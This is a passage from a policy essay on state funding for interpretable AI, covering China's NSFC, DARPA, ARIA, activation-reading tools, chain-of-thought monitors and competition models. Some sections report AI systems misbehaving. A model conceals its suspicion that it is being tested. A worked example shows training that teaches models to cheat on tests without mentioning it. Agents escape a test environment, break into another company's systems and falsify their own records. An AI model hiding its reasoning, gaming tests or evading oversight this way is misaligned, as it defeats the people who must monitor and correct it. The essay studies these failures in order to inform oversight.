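| 2025 | 48–60 | Logic and deep learning (key) | 4 of 17 |
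| 2026 | 22–30 | None | 1 of 11 |

Fusing machine learning with symbolic computing, the method meant to make neural networks explainable, was never more than one topic among many. In 2023 it was the seventh of ten exploratory topics. NSFC wanted researchers to use it to "break through the bottleneck of neural network models being unexplainable", for instance by building knowledge into pre-trained models. The other topics included the mathematics of deep learning, differential equations, privacy, brain-inspired networks and drug design. Most of these would have fitted an ordinary machine learning programme.

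In *Guide to the 2024 Annual Projects* (2024), NSFC moved the topic to the top of its list of key projects, which receive nearly four times as much money as exploratory ones. Researchers were to combine logical reasoning, knowledge and rules in an explainable framework, although the topic also called for new kinds of neural network. Large models became topics in their own right in this guide, the first NSFC wrote after ChatGPT had been out for a full year. One exploratory topic concerned how these models work, and a key project required a model with at least 7 billion parameters that could handle text, images and other data together.

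### Logic beside large models in 2025

*Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) lists integrating logic and deep learning as its first key topic. NSFC wanted researchers to build databases of formal mathematics and use them to prove theorems automatically. In such work, a neural network suggests steps and a separate program checks them by fixed rules.

Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. The checker accepts that the numbers can be written as 2m and 2n. If the network then proposes 2mn as their sum, the checker rejects the step. If it proposes 2(m + n), the checker accepts it, and the proof is complete because this is twice a whole number. A person can read every line of the finished proof but not the network's computation behind it. That hardly matters in mathematics, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on how it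 was found. A decision about a loan or a patient seldom comes with a proof, so this approach would help less there.

NSFC introduced larger awards called integration projects that year, worth 8 to 12 million yuan each. One was for a new design of general-purpose large model that separates memory from reasoning. Researchers had to train the model from scratch, with at least 7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. The separation might let people inspect what a model has stored, but the benefits NSFC named were scalable memory and efficient storage and computing.

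Funding was also more certain for the large model. NSFC planned about three integration projects for three topics, including the large model, but only about six key projects for nine topics, so the logic topic might have received nothing. One award would have given the logic topic 5% or 6% of the planned funding, compared with 17% to 20% for the large model.

Still, the 2025 guide is poor evidence that NSFC was abandoning readable methods. Another integration project was to find formulas linking the composition of metals to their strength and other properties. NSFC wanted the formulas to have a clear physical meaning, and named symbolic regression as one of the methods, alongside deep learning. It also asked for explainable methods in chemistry and for large models that could make explainable diagnoses of rare diseases.

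### What NSFC asked for in 2026

*Guide to the 2026 Annual Projects* (2026) still lists combining rules and learning as the programme's second core problem, but no topic uses rules or logic as its main method. Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, appears only as one possible test for a team's AI agents. NSFC uses the word "explainable" in one topic, about reconstructing images of very small, deep or distant objects.

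All four integration projects involve large neural networks:

- **Training theory.** Researchers are to explain why models improve with scale and why training sometimes becomes unstable, and to test their results on models with at least a billion parameters. They must also design a network that outperforms the standard one.
- **World models.** These predict how a scene will change. NSFC wants a model with around 10 billion parameters that can generate interactive video for at least three minutes and help to control robots.
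- **Pathology.** A model with at least 30 billion parameters is to read tissue slides, after training on data from 500,000 patients at 100 centres.
- **Aircraft and rocket engines.** A model with at least 10 billion parameters is to help design engines, and the team has to build at least three of them.

Training theory could make neural networks easier to understand. If researchers understand why the loss suddenly jumps during training, engineers may be able to prevent it. But a doctor couldn't use that knowledge to explain why a finished model classified one patient's tissue as cancer.

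The world model does involve rules of another kind, the laws of physics. NSFC wants it to break constraints such as the conservation of energy no more than 5% of the time. A person can check this without looking inside the network. Suppose a simulated two-kilogram ball moving at three metres per second hits a ball at rest. Their total momentum is six units before the collision and, without outside forces, must be six afterwards. If it is 4.5, the video is wrong. The calculation doesn't show what went wrong inside the network, and a video that passes can still be wrong in ways that no listed law covers. Other topics that year build symmetry or conservation laws into networks. This is a fair way to combine rules with learning, but it constrains an opaque model without making it readable, as with the credit-scoring network in which paying off a debt can't lower an applicant's score.

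The pathology project shows the change most clearly. In 2025 NSFC asked for an explainable diagnostic model. In 2026 it set targets for the number of patients, parameters and hospitals, but none for whether a pathologist could follow the model's reasoning. Such a model could make the same sort of error as the one that rated asthma patients as low-risk, and accuracy in 100 hospitals would not necessarily reveal it.

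Outside readers didn't see NSFC's recent work as an explainability programme either. The University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) summarises a reading by Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German think tank on China. The summary describes generative AI for fusion energy and biomanufacturing, which match topics in the 2026 guide, as part of a long-term strategy to embed AI across the sciences, and doesn't mention explainability.

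### A programme near its end

Planned awards fell by about half from 2025 to 2026, probably because the programme is nearing its scheduled end. Under NSFC's *Measures for Managing Major Research Programmes* (2015), such a programme normally runs for eight years, so one that began in 2022 would finish around 2029. Every project in the 2026 guide ends in December 2029. NSFC also shortened key projects from four years to three, which lets them finish by then.

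The change in project type also fits. NSFC's *Instructions for Major Research Programme Applications* (2019) describe exploratory projects as work that still has to find its direction. Integration projects build on earlier funding and concentrate on directions where a breakthrough seems likely. It therefore makes sense that NSFC offered about 25 exploratory projects in 2024, about 15 in 2025 and none in 2026. Projects from earlier years continue, so any team NSFC funded in 2025 to work on logic and deep learning can do so until the end of 2029.

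Even the absence of a topic based mainly on rules or logic is weak evidence by itself. Such topics made up 4 of the 66 in the first four guides. If NSFC had chosen topics at random at that rate, a guide with 11 topics would have included none of this kind about half the time.

Some of the work may also have moved to a sister programme on intelligent software, which is included in NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026), an English list for applicants. Two of the sister programme's 18 topics explicitly combine neural networks with symbolic methods. One covers the theory of software that joins logical deduction with learning from data, and the other covers formal proofs that such software behaves as intended. The sister programme's planned new awards totalled about 48.6 million yuan, more than those of the whole explainable AI programme that year, though most of the money was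 for operating systems, industrial software and similar subjects.

However, the schedule doesn't explain why NSFC chose the directions it did for integration. After four years of exploratory and key projects, NSFC was due to concentrate on the work that looked most promising, and it chose large models for video, medicine and engineering. That suggests either that the work on rules had not produced enough or that large models had become too useful to leave out. NSFC hasn't published an evaluation that would distinguish between these explanations. A final evaluation around 2030 may do so, if it covers what the logic projects achieved.

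### The money beside large models

NSFC planned to award about 180 to 220 million yuan ($25 million to $31 million) in new grants over five years. That is roughly a fifteenth of what Japan's MITI spent on the Fifth Generation project, before adjusting for inflation. Only part of the NSFC money was for interpretable methods.

The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that the computation for the final training run of V3, an opaque model released in December 2024, cost $5.6 million, or about 40 million yuan. That is about as much as NSFC planned to award under the explainable AI programme in 2023. DeepSeek's estimate excludes staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of chips. In February 2025 Alibaba announced plans to spend at least 380 billion yuan over three years on cloud computing and AI infrastructure. The yearly average is more than 2,000 times what NSFC planned to award under the programme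 in 2025, although Alibaba's data centres serve many purposes besides large models.

Company spending shows how strong the competition is, but the funding test is how much of the state's own AI spending goes to explainable methods. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *Project Guide for Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022) allotted 472 million yuan of central funds to a broad national AI project. NSFC's explainable AI programme planned to spend 7% to 9% of that amount the same year. In early 2025 the state set up an investment fund for the AI industry with about 60 billion yuan, at least a thousand times NSFC's plan for the year. The fund buys shares in companies over many years, so it isn't comparable to research grants, and China publishes no total for state spending on AI. Still, it is fairly clear that state spending on AI of all kinds has grown very fast while the programme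 for explainable methods has stayed small.

NSFC's awards are small even compared with the cost of training the models it describes. As a rule of thumb, a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 600 billion training tokens, which takes around 1.1 × 10²³ operations, or 1.4 times as many as Steerling took. At the rental price assumed for Steerling, one training run would cost about 3.3 million yuan. The award for the pathology project is 3 to 5 million yuan, which must also cover collecting and processing the slides. The winners will probably start from an existing model or use other funding as well.

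In the national AI project's first round of 2026, which opened in June according to NYU Shanghai's notice to applicants (2026), participants must contribute at least four yuan for every yuan from the state. An organisation that pays 80% of the cost will presumably insist on the method that works best for it, so a rule like this can push a state programme towards capability even if officials don't change its aims.

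The project office's *Guide to the First Open Projects of 2026* (2026) offers up to 43 projects covering AI agents for science, data, and computing systems. Three of them concern explanation. Teams are to build tools that detect when a large model has invented a fact or a citation, trace the claim back to evidence, and repair the fault. These tools could be very useful to a scientist, but they check claims after the model has produced them, and the model itself remains opaque.

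### Critics who build large models

Several prominent Chinese scientists have argued that large models are the wrong route to general intelligence. The most outspoken is Zhu Songchun, who left the University of California, Los Angeles in 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) with state support. Zhu calls large models "inherently uninterpretable". In a 2017 essay, he compared data-hungry AI to a parrot, which repeats what it has heard, and held up the crow as the better example to follow. Crows in a Japanese city had learned, without thousands of labelled examples, to drop nuts in front of cars and collect them when the lights stopped the traffic.

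In January 2024 BIGAI presented its own alternative, TongTong, a software agent that appears as a small girl in a simulated home. Zhu's design gives an agent explicit values as well as abilities, and the agent chooses its own tasks to satisfy those values. In a demonstration, TongTong wiped up spilled milk without being told to. An observer could in principle trace that action to a value for cleanliness, but this would explain why the agent chose the task, not how the software recognised the milk. BIGAI put TongTong's abilities at the level of a child of three or four, and those of a second version in March 2025 at five or six. These ratings are BIGAI's own and are partly based on a test its researchers devised, so they don't show how TongTong would compare with a large model on the same work.

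BIGAI also uses the models its director criticises. In 2023 its researchers built LEO, an agent that answers questions and acts in three-dimensional scenes, on top of Vicuna, an open large language model. In 2025 some of them worked with a Tsinghua team that trained Alibaba's Qwen models to write and solve their own programming problems. The use of Vicuna in LEO suggests that BIGAI's symbolic and value-based methods did not handle language as well, though a research institute can reasonably study a method it distrusts.

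Zhu Jun, one of Zhang's two co-authors on the 2020 paper about third-generation AI, helped to found Shengshu Technology. In 2024 the company released Vidu, a neural network that generates video from text. This is consistent with the paper, which recommended improving deep learning as well as combining it with symbols, but it does show that the commercial opportunities were in deep learning.

### Safety, performance and self-reliance

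Every NSFC guide opens with the aim of supporting China's leading position in international science and technology competition. Most of NSFC's complaints about deep learning are also about performance. A method that needs less data, resists disturbance and works in many fields would be a better method. The preference is therefore largely a forecast about which methods will perform best, as MITI's was in 1982. Large models have weakened part of that forecast. They still need enormous amounts of data, but they are far more general than most earlier networks.

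Safety is also part of the argument. In the English version of their paper, Zhang, Zhu and Su (2023) write that "safe, reliable, and extensible" AI technology requires an explainable and robust theory. They mostly have in mind an attacker who fools a model, as with the picture of the Alps. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and NSFC's topics under that heading dealt with privacy, poisoned training data and hidden triggers. The 2024 guide added ways to rate the fairness and reliability of models, including large ones. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 guide has a separate topic on safety, though the world model project includes planning under risk.

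Many people now want to read a model's reasoning because a very capable system might pursue its own aims. The guides don't discuss this possibility, so NSFC's programme can't show how a preference held for that reason would fare.

China's pursuit of self-reliance could favour either interpretable or opaque methods. In June 2022 NSFC was taking applications under a guide that criticised deep learning for needing so much computation. Four months later the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which made methods that need less computation more attractive. Yet NSFC left that criticism out of its later guides. The state put more effort into making its own chips and the software to run on them, and the national AI project now requires teams to move large scientific programs onto Chinese hardware. Because China's best models trail those of the United States by some months,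 it may prefer to catch up using proven methods rather than bet on different ones. Zhu Songchun tried to present his different approach as a national priority too, and in 2023 urged the government to treat general AI like the nuclear weapons and satellite programmes of the 1960s.

NSFC has never stated how much performance it would give up for explainability. Its second core problem calls for methods that are both explainable and "high-precision", as though researchers would not have to choose between the two. It did set a limit for privacy in 2022, when it called for techniques for releasing anonymised data that would lower a model's accuracy by no more than 1%. The office of the national AI project requires that repairs made by its tools against invented facts not reduce the model's general abilities at all.

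## American and British programmes that inspect opaque models

The United States and Britain have mostly accepted that the most capable models will be opaque, and have funded ways to explain, inspect or check them. This largely replaces a preference for readable methods with a preference for evidence about whichever method performs best. The new preference is easier to keep because it doesn't ask anyone to give up the better model, but it may protect people less well. The best current tools catch some problems that nobody would otherwise have seen, but in one recent test they missed most of what researchers had hidden.

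### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA, which had funded expert systems in the 1980s, called for proposals on Explainable AI (XAI) in 2016. Defense One's *New project wants AI to explain itself* (2016) reports that the agency blamed AI's opacity partly on its success. Early systems followed recognisable logic but cost more to build than their results justified.

David Gunning, who managed the programme, didn't think readable logic had solved the problem of explanation either. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) write that early systems could list their inference steps, but that summarising a program's inner workings often didn't give users what they needed. The invented radar system had this weakness, since its record listed the rules it had applied but not the reasons for them.

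DARPA wanted explanations without a large loss of performance, and it funded three strategies:

- **Deep explanation** changes a neural network so that it learns features people recognise, or trains another network to describe what it does.
- **Interpretable models** have a readable structure from the start, as rule lists do.
- **Model induction** treats any model as a black box, varies its inputs and fits a simpler model to its answers.

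Of DARPA's three approaches, only interpretable models continue the old preference. Model induction produces post-hoc explanations, and deep explanation often does too. DARPA described all three as a portfolio from which later developers could choose, so it never committed to interpretable methods.

The agency justified the portfolio with a graph that placed deep learning highest for performance and lowest for explainability, with decision trees at the opposite end. Gunning and Aha called the graph "notional", meaning that it wasn't plotted from measurements, and Rudin called it fictional.

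The programme's experiments were more careful. Eleven teams built explainable systems from May 2017, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the evaluation. People were to do a task under four conditions: with the explainable system giving full explanations, with it giving partial explanations, with it giving no explanations, and with a standard opaque system.

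Suppose people answer 80% of questions correctly using a system with explanations, 74% using the same system without them, and 78% using an opaque system. The explanations add six points, which makes the explainable system two points better than the opaque one overall, but a test of the model alone would show only that it is four points worse.

About 12,700 people took part in the user studies, according to a summary of the programme's retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). The retrospective reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved people's work only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of reading an explanation could cancel the benefit. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, which supports the safety motive but also means most explanations make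 little difference.

People also needed help to use the explanations they were shown. In one project, participants who followed a set procedure for reviewing the AI's decisions found more of its reasoning flaws than those without one. A state that buys an explainable system may gain little from it without training people to question it.

DARPA ended the programme on schedule in 2021 and left its software in a public toolkit, XAITK. The teams had worked mainly on systems that classified images or controlled simulated vehicles and game characters. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, researchers had to start again on how to explain opaque models, this time with much larger ones.

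### The AI Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output. It treated this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan called for DARPA to lead a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's body for testing models. It also called for the next national research plan to prioritise these subjects, and for a hackathon where academics would test models for transparency and security flaws.

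None of this favors a readable model over an opaque one. On the day the plan came out, President Trump did use procurement to influence language models, but his order required federal agencies to buy models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. Suppliers could show this through documents such as their instructions to the model and their test results, without anyone inspecting the model's computation.

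The plan attached no budget to its interpretability proposals, and the government publishes no separate total for such research, so it is hard to judge the plan by what agencies have spent since. Private money has also gone to this problem. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a competition in which one group of researchers makes language models deceive people and another tries to detect the deception without knowing in advance what to look for. This is a better test than checking whether a tool can find a fault its makers already know about.

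Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, had advised the White House to fund access to models as well as research. Outside researchers can't study a model's internal numbers if the company sells only its answers. Through the National Deep Inference Fabric, which Bau runs, a researcher can send a small program to the computer that holds the model. The program reads or changes the numbers there and sends back only its results, so the company can keep its parameters secret.

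By their account, research on how reasoning models work had concentrated on DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, because OpenAI did not give outsiders the same access to its own. They presented interpretability as the way for America to dominate AI. Bau was asking for money for his own project and McGrath had co-founded a company that sells interpretability tools, so both stood to gain if their forecast was believed. The motive they offered was again performance, and a state that funds interpretability to help its companies lead could stop once they lead without it.

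*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), goes further than the Action Plan. It recommends that agencies buying AI for high-stakes work favor the more interpretable system by counting the risk of an uninterpretable system as part of its cost.

In an invented example, an opaque system costs $10 million and a more interpretable one costs $11 million. The agency estimates a 4% chance that the opaque system has a hidden fault that would do $50 million of damage, and a 1% chance that the interpretable one does. With expected damage included, the opaque system costs $12 million and the interpretable one $11.5 million, so the interpretable system is cheaper. If the agency had put the opaque system's risk at 2%, that system would have been cheaper, at $11 million.

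This would be a real national preference, since it could make an agency pay more or accept a weaker product. But the outcome depends on a risk estimate that nobody can check because the model is opaque. FAS also concedes that ranking systems by interpretability is currently difficult.

### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took another approach with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that it opened in 2024. The idea was to let an opaque model design something, and to use the design only if it comes with a proof that it is safe. For a controller that charges and discharges batteries on the electricity grid, this might work as follows:

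1. Engineers write a mathematical model of the grid, including how quickly supply and demand can change. They also write a specification, for instance that the grid's frequency must stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz.
2. An AI system designs a controller and a proof that, within the model, the chance of leaving those limits is below some bound.
3. A simple checking program goes through the proof. If any step fails, the controller doesn't run.

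People don't have to understand the AI system in step 2. They have to understand the specification and the mathematical model, which are explicit. The guarantee is only as good as that model. If ε is the proven bound and δ is the probability that something happens which the model leaves out, then

Pr(frequency leaves the limits) ≤ ε + δ

A bound of one in a million means little if there is a 1% chance of an event the engineers left out of their model. In August 2019, after a lightning strike, a wind farm and a gas power station in Britain lost output almost simultaneously. The grid's frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and about a million customers lost power. A model that allowed for only one large loss at a time would have excluded this event.

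ARIA had planned to give about £18 million to one organisation to develop the AI for step 2. It dropped that plan in late 2025 because general-purpose commercial models were getting better at such work without its help. It put more emphasis on the languages and tools for writing specifications and checking proofs. So ARIA left the opaque part to companies and kept funding the explicit part. This is close to the reverse of drift, though it makes the programme dependent on models that Britain doesn't control.

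### Turning activations into text

A government that can't get a proof might ask for a translation of what goes on inside the model. Researchers call the lists of numbers that a language model computes between its input and output activations. In May 2026 the American company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method for turning them into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works:

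1. The researchers take one activation, h, from the model while it reads a text.
2. A specially trained copy of the model turns h into a short written description.
3. Another copy sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. The result is ĥ.
4. Training rewards the two copies for making ĥ as close to h as possible.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

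FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

E is the average over many activations, and h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the description was no more useful than guessing the average every time, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Anthropic's versions scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the activations rebuilt from the text missed 20% to 40% of the variation.

A description can score well without being true. If the original text mentions a historical dynasty, for example, the description may name a king who never appears in the text. This error lowers the score only slightly, because the numbers for one king of a dynasty are much like those for another. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words rather than relying on single claims.

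The descriptions have still been useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or Arabic. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of the other language, which led researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. A loan officer could make the same kind of repair to a rule list by reading it, with far less work.

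Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the method also revealed Claude's unstated suspicions that it was being tested. In a test of whether Claude would destroy files while writing code, it never wrote that it might be in a test, but the descriptions showed signs of that belief 16% of the time. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations. This matters to regulators because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than elsewhere.

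Anthropic also gave the tool to an automated auditor, which had to work out the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a small model. The auditor still failed most of the time, but it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

Failures like these limit what a clean audit can prove. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and an auditor who would find one 15% of the time, and never raises a false alarm, finds nothing. The chance falls only to

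(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) = 8.6%

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind makes the same point without the arithmetic. He expects interpretability to demonstrate misalignment in some cases, but thinks a failure to find it "tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

The method is also limited by the amount of computation it requires. The tool generates hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens per activation, a 10,000-token transcript would produce three million tokens of description, which another program would have to process.

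On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to explain networks completely. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Tools that turn activations into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They were disappointed with progress, and most existing techniques struggled with large models that work through long tasks in complex environments.

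In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and that people can now understand most single units even in very large models. He calls this a working hypothesis. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also found single units easier to interpret than earlier work had assumed, but the units were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

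Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested in their study seemed to hide this knowledge instead of removing it, a result that a state could use. A test of the model's answers might not detect the hidden knowledge.

A state could require companies to let independent auditors read a model's activations before its release, under an arrangement like Bau's to protect trade secrets. It could also require auditors to publish how often they find faults that someone else has planted. Auditors still wouldn't see whatever the descriptions leave out. And because the descriptions are post-hoc explanations from another opaque model, an auditor can't be sure that a plausible description of the model's reasoning is correct.

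### Written-out reasoning

Many leading models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can be part of the computation. A model that multiplies 47 by 36 might write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add them to get 1,692. Each new word depends on the words before it, so if someone changes 282 to 292, the model will probably answer 1,702. Such reasoning is partly interpretable by design under the practical test of Gao and colleagues, which requires that changing the readable part changes the output.

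But if the model can do the sum without writing anything down, the written steps may not affect the answer, and a reader can't tell from the text alone whether they do.

Training for performance can widen this gap. Developers reward a model mainly for correct final answers, so nothing in the reward keeps its written reasoning steps complete or in plain English. As models improve, they can also do more of the reasoning without writing it down.

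Punishing bad reasoning can make matters worse by teaching a model to hide it. Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a programming test by cheating and 0.6 for an honest attempt, and the developer deducts 0.5 whenever a monitor finds cheating in the written steps. Cheating openly now earns 0.5, less than an honest attempt. But cheating without writing about it still earns the full point, so training will reinforce that if the model tries it. In 2025, OpenAI researchers observed that a model under strong pressure of this kind kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

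In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe readable reasoning as a useful but fragile opportunity, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. That opportunity has since weakened. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

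An incident in July 2026 shows both the value and the weakness of this evidence. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) compares the official reports. OpenAI concluded that its usual monitor of written reasoning, which wasn't running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, worked from about 1,300 transcripts and found that the agents had looked for ways to falsify their own records, and had succeeded on a small scale in roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

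A state could require companies to run such monitors on their internal tests as well as their products, and to keep the records where the agents can't alter them. It could also forbid companies from training a model on the monitor's verdicts, and require them to publish the results of the same monitoring test for every new model. These rules would reduce performance only slightly, but the monitors would still miss any reasoning the model doesn't write down.

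A stricter rule would bar a new model if people could monitor it less well than its predecessor. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) similarly argue in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. Such a rule would be a preference in the full sense, since it could keep a more capable model off the market. It would also face capability pressure immediately, because GPT-6 Astra would have failed it.

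### Machine-checked output

For some tasks, people don't need an explanation of the model's reasoning because they can check the result. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

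Lean's kernel, its central program, checks each step of a proof against a small set of inference rules. The check is the same whether the step came from a mathematician, an opaque model or a random generator. People have to trust the kernel, which is small enough for experts to examine and for others to write their own versions as a cross-check. They also have to confirm that the theorem Lean checked is the one they meant, and that the proof adds no assumptions.

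The proof is therefore explicit, but it isn't readable as a whole. Reading it at one line a second, without sleep, would take a person more than six months. In Lipton's terms, the proof is decomposable but not simulatable, like the rule base with 100,000 rules. A version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, reports that computer checks confirmed both versions.

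More capable opaque models make formal verification, an explicit method, less laborious. Verifying software like that of the Paris Métro's line 14 takes thousands of proofs, which is one reason few other industries have used the method. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page now lists research under the claim that language models are making it feasible to formally verify software on a much larger scale. If that continues, pressure to build more capable models could favor proofs, because a state that requires proofs would benefit whenever the models that write them improve.

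A state could require a machine-checked proof for software that runs railway signals, encrypts messages or controls medical pumps, whether a person or an AI model wrote it. The proof would not show how the model found the design, what else the model could do, or whether the specification was right. If a specification requires only that a program return a list in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Pump software could likewise be proven to meet every requirement about dose and still send the patient's records to a stranger, if the specification did not forbid it.

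Mathematicians had studied the statement of the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, so they knew what they wanted proved. Nobody has a comparable statement of what makes a loan decision fair or a diagnosis sound. A proof could show that a lending model never lowers an applicant's score for paying off a debt, but it could not show that refusing the applicant was right.

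## What models of competition predict

Whether a preference for readable AI can survive competition depends largely on what kind of disadvantage it imposes. If a readable model needs twice as much training computation as an opaque one, it trails by about five months at the recent pace of progress, and many people already put up with delays of that size. If it needs a hundred times as much, it trails by two and a half years. If readable models can't do certain tasks with any amount of computation, they never catch up, and the preference probably needs an agreement between rivals to protect it.

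### Racing with safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

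A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two states with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 know each other's strength, and e is 0.5. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the follower to overtake it:

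1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, its score is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.
2. The follower can match that score by cutting its own safety to 0.2. It would then succeed 20% of the time, which is worth 0.2.
3. If the follower lets the leader win instead, it gets 0.5 whenever the leader's AI works, which is 40% of the time. That is also worth 0.2.

The follower gains nothing by overtaking, so the leader can keep its safety level at 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals the capability gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

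Averaged over all the capabilities two teams might have, with µ = 1, the chance of a disaster is:

| What the teams know | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team has less reason to take risks when it doesn't know that it is behind or that a rival is close. With five teams, the three figures at full enmity rise to between 80% and 83%.

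A rule that models must be readable is a precaution in this sense if it slows down the state that adopts it. Reducing that slowdown has the same effect as raising µ, because the advantage a team gains by dropping the rule is then small compared with differences in skill. When everyone's capability is public, doubling µ at full enmity reduces the risk from 67% to 42%.

AI companies are now close to the public case, since anyone can look up their benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places the top ten models within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the best score rises by 0.55 units a year. That gap of about four months would leave little room for safety in this model of competition.

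Companies nevertheless take some precautions that slow them down. Armstrong and colleagues assume one race with one winner, but companies sell a series of AI models to customers who can leave after a bad one. Their race model also treats every precaution as a pure loss, although understanding how an AI model works can help developers improve it, as with New York's electrical grid. The race model therefore probably exaggerates the pressure in ordinary commerce, and would fit better if a single lead decided everything. It doesn't explain what happened to the Fifth Generation project or Alvey, because their sponsors had no safety preference to give up.

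### Lock-in and the hardware lottery

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 that a technology can win because it got ahead early, even if it isn't the best. This can happen when there are increasing returns, meaning each new user makes the technology more attractive to the next, for instance by adding tools, training and shared experience.

In one simple model, researchers choose between readable and opaque methods one after another. Half of them value readable methods at 10 and opaque ones at 6, and the other half have the opposite tastes. Each earlier user of a method adds 0.1 to its value for everyone. Once opaque methods have 41 more users than readable ones, their lead adds 4.1 points, which outweighs the 4-point preference for readable methods, so every later researcher chooses opaque ones. If the two kinds of researcher arrive in random order, one method or the other is certain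 to get that far ahead eventually, just as heads or tails will lead by 41 in a long enough run of coin tosses.

A state could undo this with a subsidy, but the amount needed depends on when it acts. Winning back a researcher who prefers readable methods would take slightly more than 0.1 points at a lead of 41 users and more than 96 points at a lead of 1,000.

Arthur's result shows that lock-in is possible, but people dispute how often it happens. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, but the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found little evidence in 1990 that the layout it beat was faster. Lock-in also looks weaker in AI than in Arthur's model. Speech researchers left hand-written rules within about a decade, and the European Commission replaced its translation method twice in seven years. In the model, a technology's merits change only with the number of its users, while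 a real rival can improve in other ways until it is worth switching to.

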